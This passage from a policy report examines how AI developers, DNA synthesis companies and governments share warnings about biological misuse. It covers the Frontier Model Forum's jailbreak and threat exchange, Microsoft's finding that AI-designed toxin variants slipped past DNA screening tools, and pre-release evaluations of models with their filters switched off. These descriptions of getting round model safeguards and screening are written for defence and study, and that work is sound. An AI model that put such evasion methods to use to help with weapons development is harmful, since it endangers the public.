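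US privacy law supports roughly the same division. The Stored Communications Act is stricter about the contents of conversations than about account records, which a company can generally give to another private company. The act's emergency exception doesn't allow disclosure to competitors, but another exception allows disclosures a company needs to make to protect its own rights or property. This second exception fits the copying of a model much better than a worrying question about a virus. In Europe, a server address or an email address can count as personal data, so a company needs a lawful reason to share even the account signals.

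### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The main channel for such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

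- weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including information about who might be responsible;
- capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale.

The agreement explicitly covers biological risks, but an ordinary misuse attempt does not clearly fit any of these categories. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases used disguised connections from places where Claude is not available, so they probably count as threats. But a paying customer in Ohio who asks under his own name how to grow a pathogen has not gained unauthorised access to anything, and unless he uses a jailbreak or the model shows a worrying new ability, it is unclear which category covers him. The members may interpret the agreement more broadly, but a sentence explicitly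 including attempts to get help with a biological weapon would remove the doubt.

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum can currently take part in its information sharing, which is confidential. The Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses of the shared information, all related to safety or security. A company that learns of a jailbreak of a competitor's model may use the information to strengthen its own safeguards, design a test or build a profile of the attacker. The list does not include telling customers that the competitor's model is unsafe. These limits matter because a company will not admit a weakness if it expects competitors to use it in their advertising.

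### What the members say they have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that its members have successfully shared the information covered by their information-sharing agreement. Its examples include security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer dual-use questions about biology and hacking, and datasets for testing them. This guidance is the clearest benefit for biodefence that the Forum has described, because a user gains less by switching models if they all refuse roughly the same questions.

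The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, gave written evidence to a congressional hearing on cybersecurity on 4 June 2026. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) lists the exchange among the Forum's achievements, along with more than $10 million in funding for research and testing. A footnote adds that the exchange also covers biological threats.

Neither the February update nor the June testimony gives the number of warnings, how many concerned biology, how quickly they arrived or whether anyone acted on them. The information the Forum has published is consistent with members exchanging biological warnings every day or sharing only jailbreaks. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute had already called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements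 across member firms", without describing them.

The Forum has good reason to keep the contents of warnings secret, but a would-be attacker would learn very little from summary figures, for example that members had exchanged 30 biological warnings in a year, that the typical warning took four days to arrive, and that nine of them led to a ban.

The chikungunya case is a public example of one AI company warning others about a biological threat, but the result of the warning is unknown. Anthropic did not say whether it sent the warning through the Forum, or whether it had warned the companies whose models the operator turned to afterwards.

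### What competition law allows

Competition law makes companies wary of such exchanges because competitors can also use shared information to fix prices, divide up customers or hold back products. A warning about a dangerous user has little to do with any of these. Just Security presumes that existing law permits some sharing about security risks, but reports that company lawyers are too unsure of the limits to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly. Getting an opinion from the authorities often takes months, which is too slow for a warning about a recently banned user.

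The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission made the uncertainty worse in late 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. In 2026 they asked for comments on new guidance, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. a16z's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026) argues that the uncertainty hurts start-ups most, because they cannot afford a legal review of every collaboration. a16z invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point is fair. It also wants legal protection to depend partly on market power, which might exclude several of the Forum's members.

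A decade earlier, cybersecurity companies also worried that sharing threat information could breach competition law. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission declared that competition law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about computer attacks, and the following year Congress exempted such sharing in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that act as a model for AI. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools to reassure AI companies. A statement from the agencies would be the quickest of these, but it would not protect a company from private lawsuits or claims under state law.

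In July 2026, a bipartisan group of senators and representatives introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would create a legal exemption for companies that share information in good faith about certain AI risks, including the risk that a model substantially helps someone develop a biological weapon. To use the exemption, a company would have to prove that sharing such information was its only purpose. The recipient would need internal controls to limit other uses of the information.

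The exemption for sharing information would not permit boycotts, so Alder and Birch might lose its protection if they agreed to refuse the same customer. Alder would be safer sending Birch the facts and letting it decide for itself, which is also fairer to the customer.

Some critics distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Their concern has some basis, because the bill would also let companies agree to delay releasing their models if they first notified the Justice Department. Such an agreement could harm customers in a way that a warning about a user would not. If that part of the bill proves too controversial, Congress could pass the protection for warnings without it. Senators had already tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators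 sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

### The exchange on copied models

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on a competitor's answers without permission. This is the best public evidence that the Forum's members can act together.

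Commercial interest probably made this easier, because copying costs each of the three companies money and their competitors are the ones doing it. By contrast, a company that warns others about a suspicious biologist gains no revenue, and may have to admit that its own model helped him.

Copying is also easier to detect. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's campaign between May and July 2026, and a company can recognise a campaign of that size from statistics alone. The poxvirus grant application, by contrast, took about an hour, and a company needs a biologist to recognise that such an application is worrying.

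But commercial interest only partly explains this sharing. The members had agreed to share information about biological risks a year before the Bloomberg report, and Anthropic warned other companies about the dating apps even though the studio was not a competitor. By September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

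The companies cooperated less on copying than Bloomberg's headline suggests. The International Center for Law & Economics pointed out in comments to the US agencies that the companies were still unsure what they could lawfully share. According to Just Security, Meserole later told Congress that the Forum's members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify copying and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Alibaba's campaign continued for months after the exchange began, although nobody knows how much larger it would have been without the exchange.

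Stopping the copying of leading models would help biodefence. In its own research, Anthropic found that such copying can help another model gain dangerous biological abilities, even if few of the copied answers concern biology. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the new one. If the new model's developer releases it for anyone to download, even a user banned by every Forum member can run it at home.

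Copying also attracts more political attention. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, mentions copying in its headline, although the bill also covers biological weapons. Another bill would have a federal standards agency write guidance on copying (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Biodefence may benefit from a law that Congress passes mainly to protect American companies from Chinese competition.

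### Who is missing

The Forum has only six members. According to Just Security, they include neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up. SpaceXAI and start-ups could act immediately on a warning like Alder's, because they can see their users and close accounts. A start-up might benefit more than Google would, because it may have nobody on staff who can judge a virology question.

Developers who release their models for anyone to download have less use for warnings about users, because they can't see who runs a copy. They would gain more from hearing about weaknesses and dangerous capabilities before a release, while they can still change the model or decide to keep it private. But companies that rent out computers running these models could act on a warning about a user, because they have customer accounts.

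Chinese developers are probably the hardest to include. Since February 2026, Anthropic has accused seven of them of copying Claude, and knowing how Claude's safeguards fail would help them copy it again. US export controls may also restrict what American companies can tell them, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on this. But a user banned by every American company may well turn to a Chinese model next. American companies could still share the general pattern of a biological threat with Chinese developers, because it reveals little about the American models and an engineered epidemic would threaten China too.

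Resellers often know things about a customer that the developer doesn't, such as how they pay. A legitimate service that passes requests to several models could be a valuable partner because it might notice a user trying one model after another. But a reseller that makes money by evading regional blocks would probably warn the customer instead. It can also be hard to tell who owns a reseller. Anthropic found that MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, was secretly running one through a shell company. The Forum would need to check a reseller's ownership before sending it anything that identified a user.

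Academic developers of biological AI tools are also missing, although the Forum has published a brief on AI agents and biological tools. A university group that releases its model for anyone to download may have no user accounts or security staff. Like other developers of downloadable models, it needs advice before publication more than warnings about individual users.

### Should the group stay small?

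The Frontier Model Forum argues that a narrow agreement brings together the teams who can fix a problem and gives them information they can use. It also thinks companies will stop sharing if they fear penalties, lawsuits or helping a competitor. Meserole told Congress that such channels should favour "signal rather than volume", so that important warnings do not get lost. A small group is also less likely to leak. If 60 companies held a collection of working jailbreaks, a thief would only need to break into the least secure one.

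These are good reasons to restrict access to jailbreaks and account signals, but much weaker reasons to restrict access to a general description of what to look for. A user can avoid every warning the Forum's members exchange by choosing a company outside the Forum. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the exchange works. Meserole advises policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, which would favour his own organisation.

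The Forum wants to expand. In February 2026 it planned a trial with other leading AI companies, and in May it was still working on this. It could start by sending them patterns of behaviour and general descriptions, then add account signals once a company has shown that it can protect them. A start-up could act on a warning like Alder's without seeing anyone's jailbreaks. It would need only a secure way to receive the warning and someone to read it. If it had no virologist, a larger member could lend it one.

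## Warning the companies that make DNA

An AI model can only give a user information, however good it is at biology. To turn a design into something physical, the user needs DNA, which most laboratories buy from companies that make it to order. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), a US government advisory board recommended in 2006 that biosecurity policy focus on this step. The same year, a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer. Over the next few years, DNA makers began checking their orders, which gives them a chance to stop dangerous designs that no AI developer noticed.

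### How a DNA maker checks an order

A customer orders DNA by uploading a sequence of letters that stand for DNA's four chemical building blocks. The DNA maker's software compares this sequence with databases of known pathogens, toxins and regulated agents. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software checks both the DNA and the protein it would produce. The company also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose is plausible, because an order for part of a flu virus is ordinary from a vaccine laboratory but unusual from a business that does no biological research.

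If the software finds a close match, an employee reviews the order. Many of these customers will be scientists with a good reason to study something dangerous. The employee might ask the customer what the DNA is for, or ask the institution's biosafety officer whether the project exists. The company can then ship the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities. Guidance from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, also recommends recording every transfer of a worrying sequence. After an unexplained outbreak, investigators could use these records to find out who bought the relevant DNA.

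Many companies may not check orders at all. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it, but companies that screen can also fail. In one test, researchers posing as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. The 36 included 12 of the 13 tested members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen.

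Some people can get DNA without ordering it from a company. A laboratory can print DNA on its own benchtop machine, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that this may bypass a supplier's checks. A state weapons programme can make its own DNA, and people can collect some pathogens from nature. Screening is therefore most useful against people who have a design but little equipment, such as the lone novices AI developers worry about.

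### How Microsoft found a weakness and helped repair it

In 2023 two Microsoft scientists, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, investigated whether AI tools for designing proteins could produce dangerous sequences that screening software would miss. They found that the tools could, and described the problem in a technical report that October. The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in 2025.

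They spent part of the time between the two reports repairing the software. Microsoft says Horvitz and Wittmann wanted to work "quickly and quietly" with people who could make the repairs. They recruited scientists from the screening-software makers RTX BBN Technologies, Battelle and Aclid, and from the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page also lists the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit that promotes DNA screening.

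The team used freely available AI software to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, including the poison ricin, and ran them through four screening tools. At first, the tools could not detect the variants reliably. After about ten months of joint work, the repaired tools caught 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work, according to Particle News, and three of the four software providers had put the updates into use.

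The remaining 3% is hard to interpret because the team made none of the proteins. A computer can estimate whether a variant will still be poisonous, but only a laboratory test can confirm it, and the team could not responsibly make thousands of toxins to test. Some of the variants that the tools missed may therefore be harmless, and some that seemed unlikely to work may be dangerous.

A later laboratory study used harmless proteins instead. Its results suggest that the design software available at the time may not have been good enough to produce a protein that both works and gets past the repaired tools. This is reassuring about the software tested, but design software is improving quickly.

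Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then gave the repaired tools a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They cut 5,505 dangerous sequences, most of them AI-designed variants, into about 700,000 shorter pieces. Two of the tools coped well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

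This result probably makes the tools look somewhat better than they are. The researchers wanted to know whether cutting up a sequence made it harder to recognise, so they included only variants that at least three of the four tools had already caught when the sequence was whole. The test therefore reveals little about variants that the tools had missed.

False alarms matter to DNA makers as much as to AI companies, so the researchers also tested 1,036 harmless sequences. They expect current screening tools to fail eventually as design software improves, and they want new tools that predict what a sequence does and also consider the customer and any related orders. No such tool is ready for everyday use yet.

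Microsoft's approach worked well because only a few organisations had to act, and they could all update their software. It would have worked less well if the team had needed hundreds of DNA makers to keep a secret. The 2026 paper doesn't name the four screening tools when it reports how each performed, which makes it harder for an attacker to find a supplier that uses the weakest one. It also prevents DNA makers from using the published results to choose the best one.

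### Who may see the sensitive data

*Science* rejected the first version of the 2025 study because its description was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025). Horvitz was not surprised, because the team wanted to prevent people with bad intentions from reproducing it. *Science* later published the paper with IBBIS in control of the sensitive data and code, an arrangement the journal had never used before.

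Researchers who want the withheld material apply to IBBIS, explaining who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. Biosecurity experts review the application and decide how much to release. IBBIS has sorted the material into tiers by how dangerous it could be, so an applicant may receive only part of it. Approved users must sign an agreement that limits what they can do with the material and whom they can show it to. Horvitz arranged an endowment to pay for IBBIS to keep running the system.

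The arrangement lets a qualified scientist check the study without giving everyone instructions for repeating it. But one of the paper's authors works at IBBIS, so the organisation that decides who may check the work also helped produce it. A researcher from a little-known university may also find it harder to prove she is legitimate than one from MIT would. IBBIS could address both concerns by publishing how many applications it receives and rejects, and by letting rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the project. Developers of biological AI tools must also decide whom to trust with their models.

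In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how to disclose a different kind of weakness, after each found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had told the US government first. They didn't name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

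Microsoft's team could delay publishing until the software was repaired because only a handful of organisations maintained it. Cryptography is built into a huge number of products, and their makers can't replace it in secret, so the AI companies had to reveal that a problem existed long before everyone could fix it. A system like IBBIS's might let independent cryptographers check the findings without making the methods public.

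### Could AI developers and DNA makers warn each other?

AI developers and DNA makers often know different things about the same person. A developer may have weeks of conversations about what he wants to do but only an email address and a payment card to identify him. A DNA maker usually has his name, institution and delivery address, but knows only what he ordered and the purpose he gave. If they could share this information, they might recognise a danger that neither would notice alone.

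Suppose, using invented numbers, that DNA makers flag 10,000 customers in a year and one of them is planning an attack. AI companies have banned the plotter for seeking dangerous help with biology, along with one in 500 of the innocent customers. Comparing the list of flagged customers with the list of banned users would leave 21 people to investigate instead of 10,000.

The comparison would probably be less useful than this in practice, because virologists are more likely than most people to set off both an AI company's classifier and a DNA maker's software. If AI companies had banned one in 20 of the innocent customers, the comparison would leave about 500 names. AI developers should therefore warn DNA makers only about people whose behaviour was suspicious.

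A careful plotter could also give the AI developer and the DNA maker different names and email addresses. The scientists in Anthropic's cases often used resold accounts, so a DNA maker that received the account holder's details might find no match or, worse, match the wrong person. A delivery address is harder to fake than an email address because somebody has to collect the parcel, but AI developers rarely have their users' delivery addresses.

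A DNA maker could also warn an AI developer. If it refused an order because the customer had invented his employer, it could send the developer his name and email address. The developer could then check whether he had an account and whether he had discussed the order with its model. This might be more useful than a warning from the developer to the DNA maker, because the developer would have far more evidence than the DNA maker.

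US privacy law probably restricts the DNA maker less than the AI developer. The Stored Communications Act generally lets a developer share account details but not conversations, whether it is warning a DNA maker or a competitor. The act probably doesn't cover a company that only sells goods online. In *Crowley v. CyberSource* (2001), a federal court in California held that Amazon did not become a communications provider by receiving messages from its customers.

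But DNA makers have other reasons for caution. A drug company's order may reveal a medicine it has not yet patented, so its contract may require the DNA maker to keep the order secret. If a DNA maker wrongly describes a customer as a suspected terrorist, the customer might sue for defamation. In Europe, the GDPR offers less support for telling another company about a possible crime than for telling the authorities.

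The simplest legal solution is to get consent from customers and users in advance. DNA makers could state in their terms of sale that they may share the identity of a customer whose order they refuse, and AI developers could state in their terms of use that they may share the identity of a user they ban for seeking a weapon. Neither needs to share the DNA sequence ordered or the conversation with the AI. The terms should also give people a way to correct mistakes, since a false warning could stop an honest biologist from buying the DNA she needs.

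At present, a government agency is better placed to make the connection. Under a new US policy, organisations that screen DNA orders will have to report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* If an AI developer has also reported the same person, an FBI analyst could connect the two reports, but developers report few of the people they ban.

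The US government had planned to help DNA makers warn one another. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the White House science office to work with government and industry on a way to share data about "potentially fraudulent or malicious customers", as quoted by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Such a system could have helped in the 1918 influenza test, in which each supplier saw only its own part of the purchase.

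No one appears to have announced such a system by the end of November 2026. The new policy covers reports to the government, not warnings between suppliers. In June, Zakaria and colleagues were still discussing proposals to legally protect companies that share such information, and described participation in efforts to agree on common standards as voluntary and uneven. Sharing across borders is even harder. Mehta and Hopkins note that mistrust between the United States and China can prevent suppliers from exchanging information about suspicious customers, even though large Chinese DNA makers belong to the same industry consortium as their American competitors.

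### The AI companies' letter to Congress

On 3 June 2026, AI company heads, scientists and former officials published an open letter asking Congress to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces the letter, titled *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. "Nucleic acid" covers both DNA and its chemical relative RNA. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI were among the 69 signatories counted by NSCEB (2026), a federal commission on biotechnology.

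The letter warns of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers keeping biological weapons out of reach "will meaningfully erode", according to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*. It asks legislators to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and for the machines that make it. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter.

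One can fairly object that the AI companies were asking someone else to deal with a danger that, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put it, their own technology had helped create. A screening law would cost them almost nothing. But leaders of American DNA makers also signed, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They have a commercial reason to want a law, because companies that screen must compete with cheaper, faster ones that do not.

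The main Senate proposal is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026. According to AEI, it would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers to screen its orders, and would set up audits and tests in which people try to get past the screening. A separate bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop technical standards.

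By mid-November neither S. 3741 nor a related House bill, H.R. 10197, had become law. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and hopes the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, will pass the merged bill early in its term.

### The new federal policy and its limits

On 5 November 2026, before Congress had acted, the White House issued a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from approved suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. According to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government will publish a list of approved suppliers.

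The 2024 rules relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they screened. Under the new policy, NIST will test the suppliers and the software. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. Benchtop machines must block the printing of anything that a verified screener has not authorised, although the policy permits limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

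| Measure | Who must comply | Enforcement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal policy | Federally funded life scientists and the suppliers they use | Loss of funding, for up to five years | Issued in November 2026; full force in October 2027 |
| Cotton and Klobuchar's bill | Every supplier selling to US customers | Audits and attempts to get past the checks | Not passed |
| Proposed EU Biotech Act | Every business making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU | Fines of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |
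| UK guidance | Suppliers and customers | None, because it is voluntary | Published in October 2024 |

The federal policy's greatest weakness is that it covers only federally funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens receives no federal money. That figure understates the problem, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to buy DNA with a federal grant. The policy will hinder an attacker only if suppliers apply the same checks to all their customers. NTI notes that suppliers with both federally funded and other customers may do this, but nothing requires them to.

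Biosecurity experts interviewed by *Science* welcomed the policy but raised objections, according to a Chinese summary of the magazine's report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that someone plotting an attack might still split orders among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange machines already in laboratories but does not require it. Gronvall also noted that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering any.

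The American bill would close the screening gap for private customers but not the gap abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. They think a US law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would also have to screen if they wanted American customers. A determined buyer could still look for a supplier the law didn't reach. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. Today outsiders can confirm screening at only about 10% of suppliers.

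### Who pays for screening

Suppliers have to buy or build screening software and pay people to review the orders it flags. A law requiring all suppliers to screen orders would stop some from undercutting others by skipping this expense, but large companies could still afford it more easily. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench these large companies, and suggest encouraging independent firms that sell screening as a service, so that small suppliers do not have to build their own systems.

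Zakaria and colleagues cite UK and EU studies which found that the possible harm from not screening DNA orders would far exceed the cost of screening them. These estimates depend heavily on how likely an attack is and how many people it would harm, and nobody knows either with much confidence. The case for screening is still fairly strong, because a single engineered epidemic could cost more than decades of checking orders.

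Universities and the government will have to pay as well. Esvelt expects the federal policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. NIST must write the standards, test the software and maintain the list of worrying sequences, but the policy gives it these duties only "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford thinks the agency has much to do in very little time. If Congress doesn't provide the money, the government may approve suppliers without testing them properly.

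Gronvall supports screening but wants more spending on vaccines, hospitals and other preparations, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Her argument is strongest when attackers never order DNA, because screening can't stop them.

The federal policy applies to suppliers and their customers and places no direct duties on AI developers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes. Developers could still contribute money and expertise. NTI wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences, and the companies that build the most capable models are well placed to help prepare those tests. Developers could also check a new biology model against current screening software before release, and give the software's makers time to fix any weaknesses found.

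## Exchanging knowledge and test access with governments and outside evaluators

An AI developer can test how well its model answers questions about viruses, but it rarely knows which biological threats worry the intelligence services most. Government scientists may know more about those threats, but they cannot tell how much an unreleased model would increase them unless the developer lets them test it.

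In *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former US officials at the Atlantic Council think tank, argues that developers need threat information from the government to build meaningful safeguards, and that agencies need access to advanced commercial models to understand what the models can do. The Commission compares this exchange to cybersecurity, where companies and governments already warn each other about attackers. It also wants standard tests, repeated uplift trials and secure places to run them to be ready before a crisis.

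The Commission's argument is stronger than some of its evidence. It cites trials in which people with AI wrote better plans for acquiring a biological weapon, but the large 2025 laboratory trial found that AI had almost no effect on whether novices finished the work. It also writes that AI-redesigned proteins kept their dangerous function, although Microsoft's team never made the proteins. Even so, officials and developers would need something like the exchange the Commission wants just to find out how large the risk is.

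### From an agreement to a result

In the United States, government testing of AI models starts with a voluntary agreement. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of NIST, which will also check DNA screening software.

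The developer then gives the centre access to a model, often with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. Secrecy matters because anyone who sees an official's question about, for example, one step in making a particular pathogen learns what the government is worried about.

Evaluators also have to keep their questions out of the models' training data. A model trained on a test's questions can score well without being any more capable. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre and keeps private for this reason. Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about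 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified that a question could have a harmful use.

The government chose chemistry as the first subject. It announced the partnership in February 2025, and the first test appeared about 20 months later. In that time, the leading developers replaced their best models several times.

Evaluators tell developers about the problems they find, and the UK AI Security Institute provides one of the clearest public examples. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI responded to some reports by fixing software and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or retraining its classifiers.

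A national laboratory can contribute laboratory space, biologists and experience of handling secret information. OpenAI names Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico as a partner alongside the American and British testing bodies. In 2024 the company and the laboratory announced a study in which experts and novices would attempt a harmless laboratory procedure with help from the GPT-4o model. Using a harmless procedure keeps the study safe, but the researchers must then judge how far success would carry over to a dangerous one. OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’* points out that evaluators of hacking ability can avoid this difficulty because they can test the real skill on a computer.

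Finally, developers must decide how much to publish. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw sensitive ideas about biological threats out of a version of the model that didn't refuse requests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account. The experts worked in a secure setting and shared no details outside the testing group. OpenAI published only their overall verdict, that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

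Publishing the details would be dangerous, so outsiders have to trust the conclusion. The experts also used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, so their result is little evidence of what a trained virologist could get from the same model.

### One week with GPT-5.5

Non-profit testers tend to publish more than governments do. SecureBio described its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in enough detail to show what an evaluator can learn in a short time. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two unreleased versions of the model from 2 to 9 April 2026 and switched off the filter that normally blocks dangerous biology requests.

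SecureBio started with written questions. The later version of the model scored 52.0% on 322 questions about practical virology, 56.2% on the methods of molecular biology, 64.7% on work with human pathogens of particular concern, and 53.2% on 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The questions were very hard. On the first three tests, the model beat every human expert who had taken them. On the fourth, the only expert who did better had answered two questions. Experts often answered only part of a test, so the comparison is rough.

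Three biologists with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience then spent about 22 hours talking to the two versions. When they gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched those in a real but unpublished study, which it could hardly have memorised.

On dangerous topics, the model usually gave general guidance and withheld practical details. Some of its refusals still contained part of the answer, and the wording of a question could affect whether it refused. SecureBio concluded that the model's caution probably limits how much it helps novices, but that experienced people might still get useful direction for their research. SecureBio did not systematically test whether someone could deliberately break the safeguards, so it could not judge how well they would withstand a determined user.

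### What each kind of access can show

OpenAI had switched off the filter around GPT-5.5, but the model's training still led it to refuse some questions. In one set of protein-design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability.

Refusals can make a capable model look weak. Suppose an old model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 50 right, while a new one refuses 40 and gets 42 of the other 60 right. The new model scores only 42%, even though it was right on 70% of the questions it answered. Its true score could be anywhere from 42%, if it knew none of the answers it withheld, to 82%, if it knew them all. Evaluators can find the true score only by testing a version that doesn't refuse. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones in the same family because they refuse more, although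 the general trend is upward.

The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' tests and lists such versions, known as "helpful-only" models, among the methods.

Evaluators can't test safeguards on a version without refusals, though, so they also need the product that the public will use. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes such a test, done after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe questions but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. This was a disappointing result because OpenAI was treating the model as High in biological risk at the time.

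Outsiders can do much of this checking without anyone's permission. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* applied the same kind of test to 52 models from ten major developers and found a gap of more than 90 percentage points between the most and least cautious.

Early access gives the developer time to fix a problem before the public can exploit it. But a developer may change the model after the test or release a stronger one alongside it. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 with no published safety tests, although it was probably more capable in biology than GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose tests the company did publish. OpenAI may have tested Pro privately, but the results it published were for the weaker model.

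Evaluators also need records of how a model worked through its tasks, because scores alone don't show why it failed. SecureBio read transcripts of GPT-5.5 working on computer tasks and found that it reasoned well about biology but sometimes failed because of simple coding errors. A model with the same knowledge of biology and slightly better coding skills might have succeeded.

Evaluators could use records of real users' conversations to check whether safeguards work outside a test, but handing them over would invade the users' privacy. The developer could instead run the evaluator's search itself and return only totals, if the evaluator trusted it to do so properly. Government testers may also want the developer to keep no record of the questions they ask during testing.

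| What the evaluator receives | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account | How the public version treats dangerous and harmless questions | What the model knows but refuses to tell |
| A model with its outer filter off | Much of its knowledge, and how well its training to refuse works | How the complete product behaves |
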